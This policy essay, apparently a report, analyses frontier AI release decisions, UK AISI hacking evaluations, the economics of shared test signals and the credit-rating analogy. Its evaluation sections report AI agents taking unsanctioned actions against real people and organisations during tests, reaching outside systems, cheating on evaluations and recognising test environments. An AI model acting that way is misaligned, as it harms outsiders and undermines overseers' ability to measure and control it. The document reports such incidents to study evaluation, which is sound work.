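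On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The next best models scored 52.4% and 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could also complete The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. In UK AISI's May results, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Ten attempts each are too few to establish which was better. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, ten each, they would differ by three or more successes over a third of the time by chance.

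This is a less direct test because both companies had chosen their terms of access before UK AISI published its comparison, and the scores of six and three came later still. But Anthropic did not offer a model of this class to the public until 9 June, so for almost six weeks both companies could read the same published scores while offering very different access.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have decided differently because they had different safeguards, so their decisions don't establish that OpenAI accepted more risk. OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, while Anthropic was still working on its own. Two developers with the same release threshold would make different decisions if only one had safeguards it trusted.

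The developers may also have had different evidence. Each company ran its own tests and knew more about its own model than UK AISI could learn. In three of ten attempts, the newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. That result came too late to explain Anthropic's original decision, but it suggests that two models with similar scores on one set of tasks may differ on harder ones.

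Commercial reasons could also have contributed, though this is conjecture. A model that is expensive to run may suit a small number of well-funded customers better than the general public. The price might also affect how dangerous the model is, since an attacker may need to pay for many attempts. The evidence of political pressure is better, because the White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to widen access.

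OpenAI's clause on rivals probably doesn't explain the difference, because it applies when another developer has weaker safeguards, and Anthropic had kept its model from the public. Comparison with rivals more plausibly influenced Anthropic's later decision, since GPT-5.5 was by then on general sale.

Safeguards are the best supported of these explanations. Anthropic named them as its condition from the start, and it released Fable 5 to the public once it considered them strong enough. If the developers had a lasting disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, the difference in access would more likely have lasted too. But better safeguards and a comparable, publicly available rival model arrived within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

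The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports UK AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If that is right, rivals will often have similarly dangerous models within weeks, and whether one company holds back will soon depend on what the others do.

### Should developers share a threshold as well?

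Both companies now say they want common standards. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. It says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. In September 2026, OpenAI called for common measurements and national and international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

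On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI also wanted developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, and that it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. If every developer must take the same precautions, none loses customers by taking them. That argument applies to releases too, although the proposal is mainly about developing future systems.

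Developers need a common measure to apply a common threshold, but one is hard to find. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. For hacking, shared simulated attacks measure danger more directly, but they soon become too easy for the best models.

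The main argument for letting each developer set its own thresholds is that the science is immature. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that it found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that OpenAI itself wants standards that accommodate different technical approaches and accepts that applying them will take judgment. Separate policies also let companies try different methods. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54%, while the highest actual score was 34% and the median 18%. So the companies had developed useful ideas separately but had been slow to adopt one another's.

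This is a good argument for letting developers choose their own methods and safeguards, but a weaker one for letting each choose how much danger to impose on everyone else, because people outside the company bear most of the loss and have no say in the decision. A common minimum standard would deal with that problem while leaving developers free to be stricter. In the example, a rule against releasing any model with more than a 0.9% chance of the loss would stop the third developer without affecting the first two. The classified American threshold, by contrast, identifies models for government attention but does not forbid their release.

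Officials might set a minimum too strictly and block useful models, or so loosely that it changed nothing. A voluntary minimum would also have trouble attracting the developers it was meant to restrain. By joining, the third developer would give up a release it values at 1.5 units, while the first two would give up nothing. OpenAI's November proposal leaves open who would enforce its limits and what role governments would have.

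## When do decision-makers give a shared signal too much weight?

Anthropic and OpenAI both take their rivals into account when they decide on safeguards. Such a developer can use a government finding that its rivals also see both to judge how dangerous a model is and to guess what those rivals will do. The second use can lead even a rational developer to give the finding more weight than its accuracy justifies.

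*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models this problem mathematically. Morris and Shin wrote mainly with central banks in mind, because everyone in a financial market hears their announcements. The model draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which entrants win by picking the faces that most other entrants will pick.

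### How wanting to match others changes the weights

In the model, many people each choose a number. Each wants it to be close to an unknown true value and to the numbers that other people choose. They put weight *r*, between 0 and 1, on matching others and weight 1 − *r* on being right. Everyone sees the same public signal of the true value, and each person also has a private signal. The errors in these signals are independent and average zero.

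The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so halving the typical error makes a signal four times as precise. Let *a* be the precision of the public signal and *b* the precision of each private signal. Someone who only wanted to be right would give the public signal a share of the weight equal to *a*/(*a* + *b*). When people also want to match one another, the share becomes

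*a*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)),

which is larger whenever *r* is above zero.

For example, suppose the two kinds of signal are equally precise, the public signal is 0 and one woman's private signal is 8. Her best estimate of the true value is 4. She expects other people's private signals to average 4 as well, but they have also seen the public 0, so she expects their estimates to average 2. By the same reasoning, she thinks they expect one another's estimates to average 1. Each further round of guessing about guesses produces a number closer to the public signal. If *r* is 0.75, she chooses 1.6, giving the public signal 80% of the weight instead of the 50% its precision justifies.

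She has made no mistake, since this choice is the best one for her. But matching brings no overall benefit in this model, because whatever one person gains by being closer to the crowd, others lose. Society does best when everyone is as close as possible to the true value. The average loss, measured as the expected squared distance from that value, is

(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)²)/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))².

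The table shows the loss when *b* is 1 and *r* is 0.75.

| Precision of public signal (*a*) | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Loss | Loss with the deserved weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Here, a public signal helps if it is strong but does harm if it is weak. When its precision is 0.125, meaning its error has a variance of 8, people give it a third of the weight, though it deserves only 11%. They would be better off without the signal, but it would have helped them a little if they had given it the weight it deserved. More precise private signals always reduce the loss, and more precise public signals do too when people have no private evidence.

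An official body may therefore have to choose between publishing early and publishing accurately. Morris and Shin mention that Australia began reporting its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly over concern that errors in the monthly figures were making financial prices too volatile.

### How inaccurate must the public signal be?

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment of the same name, accepted the model but argued that it actually favours openness. Extra public precision increases the loss only if

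*a*/*b* < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*).

This can happen only if people care more about matching each other than about being right. The public signal must also be much less precise than a private one. The limit is highest when *r* is 0.75, at one eighth (12.5%) of the private signal's precision, so the public signal's typical error must be at least 2.8 times as large. If *r* is 0.625 or 0.875, the limit falls to about 9%. Svensson thought a central bank's information was extremely unlikely to be that poor, because central banks spend far more on analysing the economy than any private agent does.

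He also found that a public signal is better than none when *a*/*b* is above 2*r* − 1, which is one half in the example. A public signal as precise as the private ones always meets this condition.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, but noted that the second hurdle is high when people care a lot about matching. If *r* is 0.95, for instance, a public signal must be at least 90% as precise as a private one to be worth having. They wrote that whether it is that precise depends on the context.

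They also gave an example in which everyone's private signals share part of their error, perhaps because people all believe the same mistaken conventional wisdom. A central bank can publish a signal free of that error, or one that is twice as precise but contains some of it. If *r* is 0.5, the loss is 0.35 with the first signal and 0.39 with the second. Svensson thought the central bank's sources would more realistically contain less of the shared error, which would make the more precise signal better.

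James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, objected to Svensson on other grounds. They found that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger when the central bank also acts on the economy directly.

People seem to overweight public signals less than the theory predicts. *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2014) reports a laboratory version of this kind of game. On average, participants gave the public signal more weight than the private one, and that weight grew as matching mattered more to their payoffs. But it stayed below the theoretical level, apparently because participants underestimated how much the public signal revealed about other people's beliefs.

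### When matching is worth something to everyone

The harm in Morris and Shin's model depends on the assumption that matching has no value to society. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) drops that assumption and compares how strongly people want to match with how strong that desire should be for the best outcome for them as a group.

In one of their examples, investors decide how much to put into a new industry, where each investment earns more if others invest too. Investors want to match one another, but only half as much as would be best for the group, because each ignores the benefit to the rest. They therefore give public information too little weight, and making it more precise always helps.

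Better information can also make people worse off if their incentives would be wrong even with perfect information. In another example, part of the return on an investment comes at other people's expense. If others lose more than half of what the investor gains from that part, more precise information about it, public or private, makes the group worse off because investors use it to pursue the harmful gain more accurately.

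### Copying other people's decisions

People may also follow one another even when they have no wish to match, because they treat earlier decisions as evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B, when A is thought slightly more likely to be better. The first person has a private signal favouring A and goes there. The second has an equally good signal favouring B, but the two signals cancel out, so she relies on the initial odds and goes to A too. She would have chosen A whatever her signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. Everyone can end up at A even if nearly all the private signals favoured B.

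Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. A cascade rests on the evidence of the first few people, however many follow them, so a small amount of new public evidence can break it. In their example, private signals are right 75% of the time. By the thousandth person, the group has settled on the right choice 81% of the time if there are no public signals, and 98% of the time if ten arrive on average. However, a noisy public signal that arrives before anyone has decided can make some people worse off, because the first decisions then reveal less about the private evidence behind them.

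### Would developers overweight a government test?

Applying these economists' results to AI releases is an inference, because they were not writing about AI. The results suggest that a cascade might start if two developers released similar models and a third took this as evidence that its own model was safe enough. A published test could then do a lot of good even if it was not very precise.

The problem Morris and Shin describe arises only when several developers see the same finding. A result that goes only to the developer whose AI was tested is a private signal, which always helps in Morris and Shin's model. The concern therefore applies mainly to findings that rivals can read, such as UK AISI's published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

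Developers will give a shared signal too much weight only if they also want to match one another. They have a commercial reason to match rivals' timing, since a late release may lose customers. They may also want to match rivals' rigour, because safeguards stricter than rivals' can block harmless work and weaker ones invite blame. But a developer may want to stand out by being first or being known as the safest. Morris and Shin found that people who want to differ from one another give too much weight to their private signals. Nobody has measured *r*, the weight placed on matching others, for AI developers, and it would have to exceed 0.5 before a more precise public finding could do harm.

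Svensson's reassurance is weaker for AI than for central banks. It assumes that the public body knows at least roughly as much as each private one, but a developer usually knows far more about its own model than an institute can learn during brief access. The typical error of a test like UK AISI's 13 apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2024 could plausibly be 2.8 times that of an estimate based on everything the developer knows. Governments are better placed to answer questions that require secret knowledge of weapons or attackers, so a developer has more reason to weight their findings on those questions heavily.

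The value of matching depends on what developers match. Matching release dates is mostly competition for the same customers, which is close to Morris and Shin's beauty contest. Matching stricter safeguards could protect the public and make it easier for each developer to be cautious, as in the investment example. Angeletos and Pavan's warning about bad incentives may also apply, because a model with a high hacking score can be both more dangerous to the public and more attractive to paying customers.

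Morris and Shin's measure of loss also counts everyone's errors equally, but a single developer's error may be enough to cause a disaster. The table illustrates this with the earlier example of five developers considering a harmful release. It compares the results when they weight a shared finding correctly with the results when they give it the larger weight that follows from an *r* of 0.75.

| Precision of the shared finding | Weight on it | A given developer releases | At least one releases | All five release |
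|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | None | 16% | 58% | 0.01% |
| Same as a developer's own evidence | 50% (correct) | 8% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Same as a developer's own evidence | 80% (too high) | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| One eighth of a developer's own evidence | 11% (correct) | 14% | 51% | 0.05% |
| One eighth of a developer's own evidence | 33% (too high) | 19% | 41% | 4% |

When developers give the finding too much weight, each is more likely to be wrong, but it is less likely that at least one of them releases its model, because their estimates move together more closely. In this respect, overweighting a shared finding is a crude remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

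The drawback is that all five developers are much more likely to make the same mistake. When the shared finding is as precise as their own evidence, that risk rises from 0.4% to 6%.

Publishing a margin of error would not solve the problem, because people in Morris and Shin's model give the shared signal too much weight even though they know exactly how precise each signal is. A tester could instead wait to publish a noisy result until it had run more tests, as Australia did with its trade figures, but a developer planning to release within weeks might not wait for the result.

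## What happens when the common test is wrong or unavailable?

The shared findings in the last examples were noisy, but their errors averaged zero. A test can also be biased, so that its errors tend to go in the same direction however often testers repeat it. Or it can be unavailable when a developer is ready to release. In 2026, UK AISI published evidence that common test methods underestimate new models, and in September it reportedly lost early access to some of those models.

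### A finding biased towards release

In the earlier example, five developers share a government finding and each decides whether to make a harmful release. Each releases if *s* + *e* is greater than 2, where *s* is the error in the finding and *e* is the error in the developer's own evidence. If the finding is biased towards release by one standard deviation, so that *s* averages 1 instead of 0, and nobody knows this, the chance that a given developer releases rises from 8% to 24%.

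| Shared finding | A given developer releases | At least one releases | All five release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 58% | 0.01% |
| Unbiased | 8% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Biased by half a standard deviation | 14% | 39% | 1.2% |
| Biased by one standard deviation | 24% | 55% | 3.5% |
| Biased by one standard deviation, with the same bias in every developer's own evidence | 50% | 83% | 17% |

If the shared finding is biased by one standard deviation, at least one developer releases 55% of the time, only slightly less than the 58% without a shared finding. At a bias of about 1.1 standard deviations, the finding no longer reduces this probability. Meanwhile, the probability that all five developers release is more than 300 times what it would be without the finding. A missing test is safer than a biased one in this respect, because developers know that it is missing.

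The bias does this damage only while developers don't know about it. If they knew the finding was one standard deviation too favourable, they could subtract the bias and return to 24%. So a tester can help a lot by explaining which direction its errors probably go and how large they are. That explanation would not correct the overweighting that Morris and Shin described.

### Limits on computing power

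The best evidence of bias towards release concerns how much computing power a model may use during a test. Testers usually cap it to keep tests affordable and comparable. The cap used to matter little, because most models got stuck early and gained nothing from more. That seems to have changed for hacking tasks with the models of November 2025. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the testing company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual computing power.

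UK AISI let the models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so there was no obvious point to stop. The institute gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a developer's threshold.

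A few months later, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect by the length of hacking task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. UK AISI had earlier estimated that the length doubled every 4.7 months at the lower token budget, so a sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress at that rate. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, until it had at least 30 million tokens.

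Newer models gain the most from a larger budget, so the bias from a low cap grows as models improve, and a developer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. The 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 relied on comparing the new model with those already available to the public. A low cap weakens this comparison by narrowing the measured gap, so a real advance may look like no advance.

The problem is more serious in some subjects than in others. On the healthcare benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. Tests of biological knowledge may be less affected, although repeated attempts improved o1's score on cloning questions in 2024.

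A single attempt with a larger budget is not very expensive. In UK AISI's work with Irregular, attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from repeating many tasks many times. The institute now tests models at several budgets and checks whether the score is still rising when testing stops. If it is, the score is only a lower bound, and a developer that learns this knows the score is too low but not by how much.

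### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. If it acts more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or does worse at a dangerous task, the result will be too reassuring. A larger budget would not fix that. Several companies' models might detect the same clues in the same test environment. The error would then be correlated, meaning that several judges share it because they rely on the same evidence or method.

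There is good evidence that an AI agent can work out where it is running. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an open-source agent inside one of its isolated test environments. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour because of what it learned, and it is unclear how much models' awareness of being tested has distorted any government finding.

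Cheating can instead make a model's hacking ability look greater than it is, because the model may reach the answer by a route the testers meant to rule out. But a talent for finding such routes may itself be a reason for concern. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

### Different versions and common software

Even a perfect test can mislead if the developer releases a different version of the model. The early version of o1 that the institutes tested may have scored lower than the public version would have. By contrast, OpenAI said in late 2026 that the public version of its GPT-6.2 Astra model had stricter safeguards against hacking than the pre-release version UK AISI had tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A test with the safeguards off can still be a fair measure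 of what the model can do, but it is a poor guide to how much of that ability an ordinary customer can use, which depends on the safeguards in the final product.

Common software could spread an error further. UK AISI runs evaluations on Inspect, an open-source program it wrote and released in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They would like it to become the industry standard, which would make testing cheaper for new firms. But if the software mishandled a model's commands or cut off its attempts too soon, a developer might check a government result against a private evaluator's and get the same wrong answer twice. If developers also ran their own tests on it, they could be in the situation described in the last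 row of the table.

A common software error is a plausible danger, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on computing power. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 records of its agent tests and found attempts in which the model had refused the task or had trouble with its tools (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*). Either problem can make a capable model fail. The review does not establish that Inspect caused these problems, and outsiders can look for faults in Inspect because it is open-source.

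### Errors that make a model look too dangerous

A test can also be biased against release. Suppose a release is beneficial, with a true value of +1, but the shared finding makes it look one standard deviation worse. Each developer then wrongly holds back 24% of the time instead of 8%, and the chance that all five hold back rises from 0.4% to 3.5%. The public would usually still get a useful model from at least one developer, but many companies would needlessly delay safe products.

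UK AISI's most recent hacking test, whose results were published on 1 December 2026, contains errors in both directions. In the test, called Zero Energy, the model attacks the simulated network of a fictional research company, which has many of the defences a real company would use. The testers gave the models a goal but no planned route to it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

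The test was easier than UK AISI had intended. A mistake in the network's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into its outer computers. The test also had no security team to respond to the attack. The institute had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Each of these conditions could make the models look more dangerous to a real company than they are.

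Other features of the test could make the models look less dangerous than they are. Better software tools, a larger token budget or a human guide might have improved the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have counted as failures under a cap of 50 million. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

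That description is reasonable for the models' ability, but not for the danger they pose to a typical company. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same faulty network and still failed, so the mistake did not make the test easy. A developer could fairly conclude that the newer models were much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not work out how often they would succeed against a company with alert defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

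Zero Energy was also too easy. It took five months to design, build and secure, but the models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. The institute cannot use it to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to succeed than GPT-6 Astra, because both succeeded every time. The public learned of GPT-6 Astra's result almost three months after the model's release. The delay may not have mattered much to OpenAI, which had already put the model in its highest category for hacking. But a developer that relied on the government's older tests could have underestimated a similar model.

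### How UK AISI lost access and got it back

UK AISI's tests first became partly unavailable after it discovered, on 28 July 2026, that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, mostly with Anthropic's Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, since a real attacker would have it. They had also set up some of the instructions wrongly, which led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The institute stopped the related tests within about an hour and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models.

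UK AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations for about two months. It resumed most of its testing in the last week of September, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes make the tests safer to run, but they could also make a model look weaker if a real attacker would have given it freer internet access.

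On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, in which Claude models had reached outside systems during security tests. It paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and announced on 31 August that they had resumed (CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*). So for part of August, the British tester had stopped its riskiest evaluations, and Anthropic, a leading developer, had stopped letting outsiders run such tests on its new models.

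Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and did not give it to UK AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI later wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. It is conjecture, but the export controls Anthropic had faced in June may have made it cautious about foreign access.

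OpenAI was still sharing models at that point. The British government said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. But if the institute's pause held throughout, that test cannot have included the institute's highest-risk hacking evaluations.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until after American tests. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners abroad. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

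The administration dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

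Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between Politico's report and the reversal. Even a gap that short can make a tester miss the whole period for examining a model before its launch. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out two days before Politico's report. Kelly called the reported decision to withhold these models the second blow to UK AISI that month.

UK AISI can't force a company to share a model unless Parliament passes a law. Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" about access to the latest models. NDTV Profit reported that he also said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". At least one company was still sharing models voluntarily by the end of November, since OpenAI said the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. UK AISI said it would run Zero Energy on other companies' models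 too.

### Weaknesses in the American tester

If UK AISI cannot test a model, the obvious substitute is its American counterpart, now called CAISSI, but that agency has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISSI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, and other staff have left, the Associated Press reported in November.

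The centre's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, is another weakness. The computing power for a single test need not be expensive. The median successful attack on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Building new tests probably costs far more, because it takes skilled people months. A small tester may therefore have to keep using old tests after models have become too capable for them, which again risks a biased finding. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one developer seems to find it useful.

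The staff's informal reporting to a White House office could also lead to biased findings, although there is no evidence that it has. If officials did alter a finding, it would affect developers in the same way as the biased finding in the model, since they would not know to correct for it. Political pressure could work against caution. In June, Sacks and other White House advisers worried that overzealous testing would slow deployment.

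The American and British institutes are not fully independent backups for each other, because the American institute's work and the British institute's access to American models both depend on White House decisions. A single political decision could weaken both at once, even if their technical methods had nothing in common.

### What developers can fall back on

Developers have no agreed plan for a missing government test. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to its partners without a British government test, and there is no public sign that Anthropic or OpenAI postponed a launch in September to give UK AISI time to test.

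Developers have other sources of evidence, including their own tests. These can be good enough to change a decision, as when OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August after internal evaluations. But a company's tests will miss the same dangers as the government's if both have the same flaws, such as a low budget or clues to the model that it is being tested.

Private evaluators are another possibility, and the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted them. However, as the Associated Press points out, the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. Anthropic's pause in August is a mild example. The company had a good safety reason, but its unreleased models went without outside hacking tests for several weeks.

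A developer without a government finding could also set itself a stricter release threshold. In the model, the five developers would normally release whenever they estimated the value to be above zero. Without the shared finding, they could keep the chance of at least one harmful release at 24% by releasing only when their estimate was more than about 0.6 standard deviations above zero. But each would then wrongly hold back a release worth +1 about 35% of the time, compared with 8% when it has the finding. A company that did this alone would hold back more good releases, while its rivals could release as before.

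## What do the credit rating agencies before 2008 show about a common assessor?

In the years before 2008, investors around the world relied on three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, to judge which debts were safe. The agencies gave their highest grade, AAA, to huge numbers of mortgage investments that did not deserve it. Nobody has yet documented a case in which several AI developers relied on the same faulty test and made the same dangerous mistake, but the ratings failure is a close equivalent.

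The chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, said at the *Press Event on the Release of the Final Report* (2011) that Moody's alone rated 45,000 mortgage securities AAA from 2000 to 2007. In 2006 it gave that grade to about 30 every working day. By comparison, only six private American companies held it in early 2010. According to the Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006 later lost the grade.

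### How a few agencies became a common input

A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt and turns the estimate into a letter grade. The grades had a good record for ordinary company bonds. Fitch's historical data, reproduced in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), put the chance of an AAA bond defaulting within ten years at 0.19%. The issuer (the company or bank that sold the bond) paid for the rating, and investors everywhere could use it.

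Regulators wrote ratings into their rules. A bank whose investments had high ratings could hold less capital (its cushion against losses), and some investors could buy only bonds above a certain rating. These rules gave even investors who distrusted the agencies a reason to prefer highly rated bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that investors often relied on the ratings blindly and sometimes had to use them.

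Banks therefore had a strong incentive to turn risky loans into AAA securities. They did this by pooling mortgages and selling ranked claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it are worthless. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a similar pool of bonds or loans, and many CDOs contained tranches from earlier mortgage pools. Worldwide, about 60% of these investments, called structured products, were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of company bonds.

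The agencies corrected their ratings suddenly. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Investors who had relied on the same ratings learned of the mistake at the same time.

### How a small error became a large one

Coval and colleagues use two bonds to explain the central modelling problem. Each bond has a 10% chance of default and pays $1 if it doesn't default. A bank pools them and sells a junior claim, which fails if either bond defaults, and a senior claim, which fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time (10% × 10%), so the bank has made a fairly safe investment out of two risky ones. If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond.

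Most real cases lie in between. If *p* is each bond's chance of default and *c* is the correlation between the two defaults, the senior claim fails with probability

*p*² + *c* × *p*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between defaults | Senior claim fails if each bond's risk is 10% | Senior claim fails if each bond's risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 12% |
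| 1 (always together) | 10% | 20% |

An agency that assumed defaults were independent and each bond had a 10% risk of default would put the senior claim's risk at 1%. If each bond's true risk was 20% and the correlation was 0.5, the senior claim's risk would be 12%. That is 12 times the agency's estimate, although each bond was only twice as risky as the agency thought. Agencies did not need to estimate correlations when they rated company bonds one at a time.

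Pooling tranches a second time magnifies the error further. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years. The middle tranche of each pool received the lowest investment-grade rating. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided them up again, and the new middle tranche was rated AAA. But if the original bonds' default risk was 7.5% instead of 5%, that tranche's correct rating was only in the BBB range. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff and fell below the rating scale. The senior tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01% of their expected payoff at the same 10% risk.

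This helps explain why the losses were so uneven. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, a summary of work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, puts total losses through 2013 on mortgage securities without government-sponsored backing at less than $350 billion, about 6.5% of their value before the crisis. AAA securities made from subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) did well compared with other parts of the market. The downgrades therefore overstate how much money investors in ordinary mortgage securities eventually lost. Among CDOs built from the lower tranches of mortgage pools, however, 27 of 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 fell to junk.

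There is good evidence that the agencies' assumptions about mortgages were wrong. Many pools held loans from the same regions and years, so their borrowers got into trouble at the same time. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the case for CDOs had rested on the assumption that losses in one region would be offset elsewhere. Large-scale subprime lending was also new, so the agencies had few past defaults to base estimates on.

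However, the agencies did not all make the same assumptions. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a comparison of CDO ratings by Moody's and S&P, found that the two disagreed considerably about correlations and even about the quality of the underlying assets, yet usually approved AAA tranches of identical size. The paper therefore suggests that something other than a shared model made their ratings converge.

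### Adjustments and fees

One possibility is that the agencies adjusted their models' results. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and compared the size of the AAA tranches that a leading agency approved with the size its own main model implied. A draft of the paper reports that the approved tranches were 12.1% larger on average. CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

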